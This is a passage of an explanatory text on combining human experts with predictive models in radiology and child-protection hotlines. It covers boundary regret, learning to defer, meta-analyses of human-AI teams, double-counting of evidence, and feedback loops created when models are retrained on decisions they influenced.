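Suppose a set contains 100 patients, half of them ill, and no model in the class can distinguish the ill from the healthy. The best a model can do is predict 0.5 for everyone, with an error of 0.25. A doctor says "ill" for 40 of the 50 ill patients and 10 of the 50 healthy ones. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the guaranteed gain is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. The fitted line predicts 0.8 when the doctor says "ill" and 0.2 otherwise, which reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.16. If the doctor's answers were unrelated to the illness, the line would be flat and the answers would not affect the predictions.

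A test of the idea used 500 chest X-rays and eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists did about as well as the models overall. But all eight models predicted atelectasis for 148 of the patients (29.6 per cent), so their predictions could not distinguish between these patients. Within this group, the radiologists' answers correlated with the truth better than any model's.

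The reported error rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not, so the errors can be counted.

| Who decides | Healthy patients correctly cleared | Ill patients missed | Total errors | Share ill among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight models | 0 | 0 | 42 | – |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 41 | 49% |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 51 | 59% |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 41 | 47% |

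The radiologists clearly had information that the models lacked. When radiologist 1 cleared a patient, the chance of atelectasis fell from 72 to 49 per cent. Yet letting any of them overrule the models in this group would have prevented at most one error.

The ground truth here was also the majority vote of five other radiologists looking at the same X-rays, so a mistake that radiologists share would count as extra knowledge. But these readers saw only the image, and Alur and colleagues point out that a doctor who can examine the patient might add more.

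A wider class of models could also shrink the sets. In a second experiment, people guessed from photos whether groups had succeeded in solving an escape room. The experiment compared their guesses with every possible small decision tree that used 33 recorded features of the photo. A model built to be at least as good as any of those trees was right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for the best group of people. Even so, among photos for which the model gave similar predictions, people's guesses carried information about the outcome.

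### Knowledge that wouldn't change the treatment

When radiologist 2 cleared a patient, the chance of atelectasis fell from 72 to 59 per cent. If the rule is to treat whenever illness is more likely than not, that patient should still get treatment, so the reading doesn't change the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that tests like those of Alur and colleagues measure the wrong thing, because an expert's information is valuable only if it changes the best action.

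They measure this with boundary regret, which is how much we would lose by sticking with the model's action after hearing from the expert. Let a be the best action given the model's probabilities, and b′ the probabilities after the expert's answer. Then

boundary regret = (expected reward of the best action under b′) − (expected reward of a under b′)

Suppose the model would choose action a without consulting the expert. Once the expert answers, the gain is how much better the best action is than a, judged by the model's updated probabilities. The gain is zero if a is still the best action. Shah and colleagues prove that the average gain over the expert's possible answers equals the value of consulting the expert. This is because the updated probabilities average out to the model's original one, so sticking with a is worth the same on average whether or not anyone asks the expert. Any gain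 therefore has to come from answers that change the action.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.30 probability of disease. There is a 0.25 chance that a reader will raise this to 0.60; otherwise the reader will lower it to 0.20, so the average remains 0.30. If every correct action earns a reward of 1, treatment is best when the probability of disease is above 1/2. If treating an ill patient earns 5 and leaving a healthy one alone earns 1, treatment is best above 1/6.

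| | Probability of disease | Threshold 1/2: treat / don't treat | Threshold 1/6: treat / don't treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.30 | 0.30 / **0.70** | **1.50** / 0.70 |
| Reader is worried (chance 0.25) | 0.60 | **0.60** / 0.40 | **3.00** / 0.40 |
| Reader is reassured (chance 0.75) | 0.20 | 0.20 / **0.80** | **1.00** / 0.80 |

With the threshold at 1/2, the model's decision is not to treat. A quarter of the time the reader is worried, and switching to treatment then gains 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so consulting the reader is worth 0.05 on average. Asking makes sense if the reading costs less than that. With the threshold at 1/6, the same information from the reader is worth nothing, because treatment is best whatever the reader says.

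Shah and colleagues checked how often this matters, using one chest X-ray model and five radiologists who had each read 500 images for five conditions. For each of the 25 combinations of reader and condition, they took the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth. They varied the rewards to set the treatment threshold at 1/2, 1/6 and 5/6. For each combination, they then measured the correlation between how much the reader improved the prediction for a case and the boundary regret.

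| Treatment threshold | Average correlation | Combinations in which the reader ever changed the best action | Strongest disagreements that were worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.48 | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 | 28% |
| 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 | 97% |

The last column covers the tenth of cases in which model and reader disagreed most. If a hospital with a threshold of 5/6 had sent those cases for review, it would have wasted nearly all of its readers' time. The negative correlation in the bottom row is less informative because it comes from only seven combinations.

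They also compared ways of choosing which 10 per cent of cases to review. At a threshold of 1/2, choosing by expected boundary regret raised the average reward by 0.088 per case. Choosing the cases closest to the threshold raised it by 0.074, and choosing those where the reader should add the most information raised it by only 0.046. At a threshold of 1/6, the gains were 0.100, 0.097 and 0.061 respectively, and at 5/6 no method gained more than about 0.003. So a hospital that reviews the cases nearest its treatment threshold would get most of the benefit without modelling its readers.

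The gains would probably be smaller with a better model. At a threshold of 1/2, even reviewing cases at random added about 0.39 per reviewed case, which means the model's own action was wrong in at least 39 per cent of them. The regression that estimated the updated probabilities could also correct the model's miscalibration, so that part of the improvement might have been possible without a reader. Boundary regret is sensitive to miscalibration. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, a systematic shift in the model's probabilities led the estimate to indicate value in about half of the cases that had none.

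Someone also has to set the method's rewards. At a hotline, the agency must decide how many unnecessary visits are worth making to find one child in danger. If it sets that number badly, the method will send reviewers to the wrong families, and Shah and colleagues warn that it could remove human review from whole groups of people.

### Learning when to hand over a case

Boundary regret measures the value of asking an expert. Learning to defer goes further and trains a program to decide whether the model or an expert handles each case. The program picks whichever one's mistakes are expected to do the least harm, whereas the hybrid model described earlier relied on experts wherever they seemed to agree.

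Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) set out the objective for several experts. For each training case, the loss is

- 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 if it answers and is right;
- c_j if the program defers to expert j, where c_j is usually 1 if that expert is wrong and 0 if right, and can include a fee for the expert's time.

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* that the best rule is to choose whichever of the model and the experts has the lowest expected cost, given the recorded facts. Suppose the model is wrong on 20 per cent of scans of a certain kind, a general radiologist on 12 per cent and a chest specialist on 5 per cent. If the general radiologist's time costs as much as 0.03 errors per scan and the specialist's as much as 0.12, the expected costs are 0.20 for the model, 0.15 for the general radiologist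 and 0.17 for the specialist. The program should send these scans to the general radiologist, although the specialist is more accurate.

Developers can train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model concentrates on cases the experts find hard. They can also keep an existing model and train only the rule, which suits a hospital that bought its model. Either way, a count of errors changes in jumps, so the training program has no slope to use, and developers replace the count with a smooth substitute.

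With a poor substitute loss, a program can choose the wrong expert even with unlimited data. Montreuil and colleagues give an example in which the program also decides whether to buy the expert extra information. One expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without the information. But one natural-looking substitute scores the first expert at 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 and the second at 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40. The program then picks the second expert, which has the lower score, because the first expert's score includes the 0.90 option that nobody would use.

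Their setting is useful because which expert is best can depend on the information each one sees. Suppose a generalist is wrong on 15 per cent of cases with or without a patient's old scans, while a specialist is wrong on 25 per cent without them and 5 per cent with them. If fetching the scans adds a penalty of 0.04 to the error rate, the best choice is the specialist with the scans, for a total loss of 0.09.

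### Experts who differ, change or know better than the label

The calculation is much harder with hospital and hotline records than in these examples. Montreuil and colleagues assume that the training data contain every expert's answer to every case, but an agency normally has only one decision per case. It can still estimate a worker's error rate from that worker's own cases, provided those cases were comparable with everyone else's and their outcomes are known.

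A developer might avoid the problem by treating the whole staff as one expert, but this can lead to more errors. Suppose half of the doctors are wrong on 4 per cent of a certain kind of case and the other half on 24 per cent, while the model is wrong on 16 per cent. The doctors' average error rate is 14 per cent, so the model always defers on these cases. If it deferred only when one of the better doctors was on duty, the error rate would be 10 per cent.

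Experts also change, but Mao and colleagues and Montreuil and colleagues both represent each expert as a fixed function from cases to answers. This is reasonable when the expert is another computer model, but not when it is a person. Suppose a model is wrong on 15 per cent of a certain group of scans and learns to defer them to a radiologist who is wrong on 10 per cent. If a new colleague who is wrong on 20 per cent takes over, the model will go on deferring those scans, although patients would be better off with its own answers. Deferral may even make an expert less accurate, since a doctor who now sees only difficult cases may get tired or lose practice on ordinary ones.

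An agency could guard against outdated error rates by having both the model and a person assess a small random sample of cases, and updating the rates regularly. If a doctor is wrong on 40 of 200 such cases, the true rate is probably between 15 and 26 per cent, which is enough to show that it has risen from 10 per cent. A change confined to one rare kind of case would be harder to detect.

In many workplaces, a person decides when to rely on the model. One doctor might ignore a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, and another for patients over 65. A score that is best on average could then be poor for the patients on whom each doctor follows it. Alur and colleagues (2024) prove that a single score can be nearly as good as any model in the class for every such doctor, if the developer chooses the indistinguishable sets with these habits in mind. The proof requires each doctor's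 habit to depend only on the recorded facts, so it doesn't cover a doctor who ignores the score because of something noticed at the bedside, which is often the best reason to ignore it.

The most serious problem comes from scoring experts against a flawed outcome. Suppose call workers screen in 100 reports about families with a history of substance abuse, and five of the children later enter foster care. If foster care is the label, the workers count as wrong 95 times, and a model that predicts no placement counts as wrong five times. A deferral program will learn never to leave such a report to a worker, even if every visit was worthwhile. It takes cases away from experts exactly where they know something the label doesn't capture, and more data makes it do so more reliably.

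Better training objectives can't solve this, because they all assume the label is correct. Before letting the program decide which cases go to the experts, a developer could use a panel or a second outcome to check a sample of the cases in which it overrules them.

A person can assess some parts of a case and leave the rest to a model. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) study which parts a person should assess, using papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. AI models rated each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, and the aim was to predict the average score from human reviewers. Adding human ratings of three well-chosen aspects worked almost as well as adding human ratings of all ten.

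Asking humans helped most on aspects where their ratings varied in a way that the AI's ratings couldn't predict, and where this variation affected the final score. A large gap between human and AI ratings is not enough, because if the AI's ratings are always one point too high, a developer can subtract the point without asking anyone. A language model produced the human ratings in this study from existing reviews, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic, though they held up when the ratings and the target score came from different reviewers.

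### How well do human–AI teams perform?

People may have useful knowledge and still not use it well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations.

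Teams of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

In one experiment, human input made an AI's decisions worse on one task and better on another. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds, with help from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so their changes to its answers introduced more errors than they corrected. On the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That fits these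 results, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The results are very similar. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also left out simple predictive models, so it provides only indirect evidence about risk scores like Allegheny's.

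We should be careful about concluding that hotlines and hospitals should remove people whenever the model scores better. When people and models identify birds, researchers can say with confidence who was right because the species is known. At a hotline, "the model is better" normally means only that it predicts foster placement better.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can misuse good advice by treating it as new evidence when it isn't. Suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4. A blood test multiplies the odds by four, so the doctor now puts the chance at 50 per cent. An AI that has seen the same test also reports 50 per cent. If the doctor takes this as independent confirmation and multiplies the odds by four again, her estimate rises to 80 per cent when it should still be 50.

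Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when it makes AI advice harmful. In their model, a person and an AI each see some of the available clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person's average squared error after seeing the AI's estimate is

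1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ_A measures how much information the AI has, τ_H how much the person has, and τ_0 how much both knew at the start. If the AI's information doesn't overlap with the person's, the second term disappears and the person combines the evidence perfectly. The table shows the errors when τ_0 and τ_H are both 1 and the person already knows 70 per cent of the AI's clues.

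| AI's information (τ_A) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.512 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | Person with AI |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.464 | AI alone |

A weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because it offers little new information and the person double-counts what they already knew. A somewhat stronger AI adds enough new information to outweigh the double-counting. An even stronger AI does better without the person. The AI's advice always helps the person if less than half of its clues are familiar to them. With these values of τ_0 and τ_H, the team never outperforms both of its members if more than 75 per cent of the clues are familiar.

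Call workers at Allegheny's hotline could count the same evidence twice, because the tool computes its score from the same records they look up. A worker who has just read about a parent's time in jail may raise their estimate of the danger, then raise it again because the score is high. Showing workers what the score already takes into account might help them concentrate on what the caller said. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss.

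This model is theoretical, and Amin and colleagues haven't yet measured the overlap in any real workplace. People also make the opposite mistake. In Wildeman's transcripts, caseworkers seldom changed a decision to match a score, which suggests they didn't treat it as strong new evidence.

### Whether people can learn to use the advice

Amin and colleagues' conclusion that a strong enough AI will eventually do better alone assumes that people never learn to use its advice properly. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked again at the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave people little chance to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people found out the right answers.

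Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its output. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), though the range of uncertainty included no gain. This makes sense, because an explanation doesn't help much if people can't find out whether it was good. But no experiment in the set varied the feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways.

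If feedback is what makes the difference, it is hard for call workers in child protection to learn when to trust the model, because their feedback is one-sided, like that of doctors who withdraw treatment. Visits to families with low scores can teach them when to distrust a low score, but if they dismiss a report with a high score, they don't find out whether the score was right.

### Trials with real families

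Most studies of human-AI teams measure the decision but not its outcome. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits but usually measured performance on a short-term task instead of patients' health. Two randomised trials in child protection did follow what happened to the children.

*Better Together?* (2025) linked a trial of an algorithmic tool to statewide hospital records. Children came to less harm when workers had the tool. The number of children in the worst 1 per cent of an index of harm fell by 60 per cent, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. The tool's score summarised each family's history with social services, and it appears to have helped workers respond to the current allegation and direct visits to children in greater need, whatever their past contact with the agency. If so, the workers avoided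 double-counting the history by leaving it to the score and using their own judgement on the allegation.

In a trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities grew. The fall in reports is encouraging but ambiguous, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting.

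Both trials compared staff who had a score with staff who didn't, so they are good evidence that a score can help staff. Neither trial compared staff who had a score with the score alone, so they don't show how much human judgement adds. To measure that directly, an agency would have to follow the score automatically for some families, which would be hard to justify when the result could be a child's removal.

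Random checks on overrides would be easier to defend. Suppose supervisors overrule the default and dismiss 400 high-scoring reports a year. The agency could choose 100 of these at random and visit the families anyway. If caseworkers found danger much less often in these families than in those whose reports had the same scores but weren't dismissed, the supervisors would know something that the score doesn't capture. If they found it just as often, the overrides would be leaving children in danger for no good reason.

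## What happens when a model learns from decisions that AI has influenced?

Once a hotline shows its workers a risk score, the decisions they record partly reflect the score. The next model trained on those decisions therefore learns from the old model as well as from the workers. Its advice then affects the next set of records, and the loop repeats with each update. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided this loop by using records of calls from before Allegheny County had a tool, but such records become less useful each year as families and services change.

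Scores seem to change what workers decide. Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) found that decisions at a child-maltreatment hotline moved closer to a scoring tool's assessments after the tool came into use. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less-experienced hotline workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had screened calls before the tool existed. This may be because the senior workers learned the job without a score, in which case the records will increasingly reflect the score as those workers retire. But if the difference comes from experience itself, the newer workers may rely on the score less as they gain experience.

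Some organisations never retrain their models, so those models can't learn from decisions they have influenced, though they may become outdated. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, suggests that hospitals often put models into use without a strategy for updating them.

### Where repeated retraining leads

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, work out where the loop ends. Let u be the quality of a model's answers compared with the right answers, from 0 for worthless to 1 for perfect. People who see those answers then make decisions of quality

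Δ(u) = u + δ

where δ is how much they improve on the model, or a negative number if they make its answers worse. Plotted for every u, this gives a curve. Sühr and colleagues assume for simplicity that the next model copies the recorded decisions perfectly, so its quality is Δ(u). Retraining stops changing anything at a stable point, where Δ(u) = u.

Two invented curves show how the quality of people's decisions could depend on u, the quality of the model they use. On the first, 0.46 + 0.5u, people improve on any model below 0.92. On the second, 0.30 + 0.5u, they make the answers of any model above 0.60 worse.

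| Model | Climbing: advice | Climbing: assisted decisions | Falling: advice | Falling: assisted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Third | 0.87 | 0.895 | 0.675 | 0.638 |
| After many updates | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each update halves the distance to the stable point, because both curves have a slope of one-half. A model that starts above the stable point therefore gets worse. On the climbing curve, if a hospital bought a model with a quality of 0.98 and repeatedly retrained it on its doctors' decisions, the quality would fall to 0.95, then 0.935, and eventually 0.92.

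The developer's own tests wouldn't distinguish the climbing case from the falling one, because they compare each model with the latest recorded decisions and the match is perfect in both cases. The developer would need the right answers to see the difference, but is using decisions as labels because those answers are unavailable or too expensive.

A curve can also have several stable points, in which case the quality of the first model may determine which one is reached. Suppose assisted decisions have a quality of 2u − 0.75 when the model's quality, u, is between 0.65 and 0.85. Their quality is 0.55 with worse models and 0.95 with better ones. If the first model's quality is 0.74, quality falls to 0.73, 0.71, 0.67, 0.59 and finally 0.55. If the first model's quality is 0.76, quality rises to 0.77, 0.79, 0.83, 0.91 and finally 0.95.

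Real models copy decisions imperfectly. If each new model is 0.02 worse than the decisions it learned from, the models on the climbing curve settle at 0.88 instead of 0.92. This 0.04 drop is twice the copying error because losses carry over from one update to the next. But a model that averages away its users' random mistakes can be better than the decisions it learned from, which would raise the stable point.

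### Packing knapsacks with advice

Sühr and colleagues estimated part of such a curve in an online experiment. Participants solved ten knapsack problems each. For each one, they had three minutes to choose from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, to get as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could score every answer as a percentage of the best possible value. They analysed data from 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed the study. Some participants had no advice, and others saw the solutions of one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72 to 92 per cent.

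In the main comparison group, people without advice scored 90.9 per cent. Those who saw the weakest model's solutions scored 89.4 per cent, and those who saw the strongest model's scored 92.6 per cent. People scored about 17.5 points higher than the weakest model when they saw its solutions, but only 0.5 points higher than the strongest when they saw its solutions, a difference that chance could explain. Sühr and colleagues estimate that performance would settle near 92 per cent with repeated retraining.

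If we draw a straight line between the weakest and strongest models, a first model at 72 per cent would lead to a second at 89 and a third at about 92. This is reassuring about the loop but less so about the advice, since 92 per cent is barely better than people managed alone. The line is nearly flat because most of the quality came from the participants.

Participants also sometimes submitted their own solution when the model's was worth more, even though the screen showed both values. Always picking the better of the two would have raised the curve and its stable point. Larger bonuses made no measurable difference, though the researchers tested them only on people without advice.

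To avoid the cost of repeated rounds, Sühr and colleagues trained all six models on optimal solutions rather than on participants' answers, so the 92 per cent is inferred from the curve and was not observed in an actual loop. They tested no model above 92 per cent, so we don't know whether people using a better model would have done worse than the model itself. The result also depends on the measure used. When the researchers counted only perfect solutions, people improved on every model and there was no stable point in the range tested.

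The estimate shouldn't be applied to doctors or call workers. They know much more about their task than these participants, 97 per cent of whom had never heard of the knapsack problem, and this knowledge could raise the curve. But bad advice is harder to reject in medicine, because a doctor can't check a diagnosis the way anyone can check a knapsack's value by adding it up. Professionals may also use a tool for years. If they lose skill over that time and the climbing curve drops to 0.42 + 0.5u, the stable point falls from 0.92 to 0.84.

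### Agreement that comes from the advice

AI assistance can also make experts agree more. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to choose radiation doses for cancer patients partway through treatment, first on their own and then after seeing an AI system's recommendation and its predictions of tumour control and side effects. Nine doctors assessed eight patients with lung cancer, and eight doctors assessed nine patients with liver cancer.

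The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in doses that comes from differences between patients rather than between doctors. With assistance, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. Agreement was still low, and the size of the increase is very uncertain because there were so few patients. For lung cancer, the 95 per cent interval was 0.00 to 0.43 before assistance and 0.04 to 0.58 after.

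The doctors changed 57 per cent of the lung doses and 47 per cent of the liver doses. They usually moved towards the recommendation, and moved further when they had started further away. This alone can make doctors agree more. Suppose one doctor chooses 2.0 units per session, another chooses 3.0, and the system recommends 2.6. If both move halfway to 2.6, to 2.3 and 2.8, the gap between them halves whether or not 2.6 is a good dose.

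The advice may also have helped the doctors notice something important, in which case their agreement would be a good sign. Niraula and colleagues had no record of the right dose, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. The advice also influenced some doctors more than others. Two of the nine never changed a lung dose, and one of them wrote that several trials had shown no benefit from higher doses. Their decisions are better independent evidence than those of a colleague who moved halfway to the recommendation each time.

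AI influence on decisions is a serious problem for any method that infers correctness from agreement. Suppose ten call workers would each screen in 80 per cent of a certain kind of report. A new tool gives these reports high scores, which change the decision in four out of five cases where a worker would have dismissed the report, so the workers now screen in 96 per cent. A decision model can predict this easily, because the tool computes its scores from the same recorded facts that the model uses. No single worker dominates the prediction, so the reports enter the high-agreement set.

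Label amalgamation would then treat all these decisions as expert judgement, although 16 in every 100 came from the tool. If the tool predicts foster placement, the construct gap also returns, because some of the workers' decisions now reflect its predictions.

### When the same labels train the model and score its users

A study can also overstate the benefit of AI assistance if it scores people against the kind of labels the model learned from. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested this with 51 Hungarian high-school students who had no medical training. The students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI model and once without, 28 days apart. The model had learned from the labels in a public collection, and it matched the collection's labels on 70 per cent of the 50 images.

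Assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent when measured against the public labels. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiology trainees to grade the images without seeing those labels. They graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful, between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, assistance raised accuracy only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, a rise that was not statistically significant (p = 0.178).

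Most of the original improvement came from the 23 doubtful images. Judged by the public labels, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 7.7 points on those images and by 2.5 points on the others. When Baltay and colleagues counted all the doubtful images as healthy, or all as diseased, the benefit over the full 50 was no longer significant. The students had apparently learned from the model how doubtful knees are labelled in the public collection, which isn't the same as learning to recognise the disease. The next model, if trained on the students' assisted answers, would learn that labelling too and would score well against the public labels.

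The panel isn't a reliable measure of the truth either. Agreement between its members' independent grades was low, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full five-grade scale and 0.38 for the distinction between healthy and diseased. On average, they also graded the knees as more diseased than the public collection's labels indicated. The study shows that the benefit depends on which experts supply the answers, but not which experts are right.

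There may still have been a small real benefit. Between their answers just before and just after seeing the model's, students corrected 61 mistakes and introduced 40 on the settled images (p = 0.046). But 21 of those 27 knees were diseased, so answering "diseased" every time would have scored 77.8 per cent. The results come from untrained teenagers, few images and a deliberately mediocre model, so they may not apply to radiologists.

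### Predictions that change the outcome

A model's advice can also change outcomes, so training on outcomes instead of decisions doesn't avoid the feedback loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews research on predictions that affect outcomes and distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones, which prompt people to prevent the predicted event.

Doctors' pessimism can be self-fulfilling, and retraining can push a model's survival estimates even lower. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance, so doctors withhold the machine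 and the patient dies. After several years of such deaths, the hospital retrains the model, which then predicts a 0 per cent chance for these patients. The machine may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no records from those years of transplant patients treated with it.

Retraining can undo the benefit of a self-negating prediction, one that leads people to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose 40 of 100 similar patients would develop dangerously low blood pressure if none were treated, but only 10 would if all were treated early. Suppose doctors treat twice the percentage of patients that the model predicts will develop the condition. The first model correctly predicts a 40% risk without treatment, so doctors treat 80 patients and 16 of the 100 develop the condition. A model retrained on those records predicts a 16% risk, so doctors treat only 32 patients and about 30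 of the 100 develop it.

With further updates, the prediction swings back and forth by smaller amounts until it settles at 0.25. Doctors then treat 50 of every 100 patients, and 25 of the 100 develop the condition. The final model is perfectly calibrated and retraining no longer changes it, but nine more patients in every 100 fall ill than if the hospital had kept the original model.

After deployment, the original model would have looked badly wrong, because it predicted a rate of 40 per cent and the observed rate was 16 per cent. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves, for a simple setting, that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the risk of any patient group. A loss of calibration can therefore be a sign that the model helped patients. It can also mean that the patients have changed or that the advice did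 harm, so a hospital has to find the cause before correcting the model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating a tool on records it has influenced may remove the signals that made it useful.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest predicting the outcome under each treatment. In the blood-pressure example, the model would give two risks, 0.40 without early treatment and 0.10 with it. Neither depends on how many patients doctors treat, so retraining would leave both unchanged. Like reweighting, though, the method can't help the transplant patients if none of them gets the machine, and it can mislead if doctors act on information missing from the records.

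In child protection, a risk score can change the event that developers use as a label. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a trial in Northampton County in which using a score increased foster placements among the highest-risk children. If a placement model has this effect, a model retrained on the new records will learn that such children are even more likely to enter care. The added placements might reflect children who needed protection and would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or they might only reflect staff acting on the score. The placement records would look the same in both cases. The effect isn't inevitable, since *Better Together?* found no increase in investigations or services for high-scoring children when workers had a score.

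### Predictions that hide the outcome

A model's decisions can also determine which outcomes are available to train its successor. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can cause serious problems even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. In the paper's example, every loan applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants are of one type and the rest are of another. The model has one adjustable number, which can't be negative. Raising it increases predicted repayment for the rare type and lowers it for the common type.

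With complete records, the best setting is zero, which treats both types alike. But a lender who starts with any positive setting approves only the rare type, sees all of them repay, and retrains the model to the highest setting allowed. The model is then as wrong as it can be about nine in ten applicants, even though its predictions for approved loans look excellent.

As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues train each update on the worst cases within ranges of possible rates, much as Chen and colleagues do for a single model. This limits how much an update can differ from the one complete records would give. In a simulated lending test, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. As before, we can't confirm from the records that the ranges contain the true rates.

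### Keeping records that a later model can use

An agency can protect its future training records, but no single safeguard solves every problem.

| Safeguard | What it provides | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Record the expert's judgement before showing advice | A decision made without the current advice | Outcomes still follow the final, assisted decision |
| Withhold advice in a random sample | Decisions and outcomes without the current advice | People in the sample lose any benefit of the advice |
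| Log the source of every label | A way to find and exclude influenced labels | The influence itself |
| Keep an independently assessed test set | A warning when quality falls | Mistakes the assessors share |

Recording a first judgement is the easiest way to get new decisions that the current advice hasn't affected. In the knee study, students gave a provisional answer before they saw the model's, and those answers matched the public labels 60.4 per cent of the time, the same as in the session without AI. A child-protection team could do this with little disruption. In the *Better Together?* trial, teams heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, so they could have written down a provisional decision at that point. However, people may put less effort into a first answer if they know help is coming, and a single session can't show whether that happens over time.

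Withholding advice at random is the only one of these safeguards that also produces outcomes unaffected by the current advice. *Better Together?* did this to evaluate the tool. It randomly assigned whether workers could see a score for 4,681 children, and kept families who were reported again in the same group. An agency could also retrain a placement model on the families whose workers saw no score, but it would still lack outcomes for the reports that workers dismissed.

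The cost of withholding advice is real if the tool works. In that trial, children whose workers had the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, study how many people to leave without advice. Suppose each such person costs one unit, and a model trained on n of them makes errors that cost 1/√n for each of the N people in the population. The total cost is

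n + N/√n

which is lowest when n = (N/2)^(2/3). With 2,000 people, the agency should withhold advice from 100, at a total cost of 300. With 16,000 people, it should withhold advice from 400, at a total cost of 1,200. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that a well-chosen sample can keep the total cost growing only in proportion to N^(2/3), as it does here. Small agencies are at a disadvantage, since the sample is 5 per cent of the smaller population but only 2.5 per cent of the larger one.

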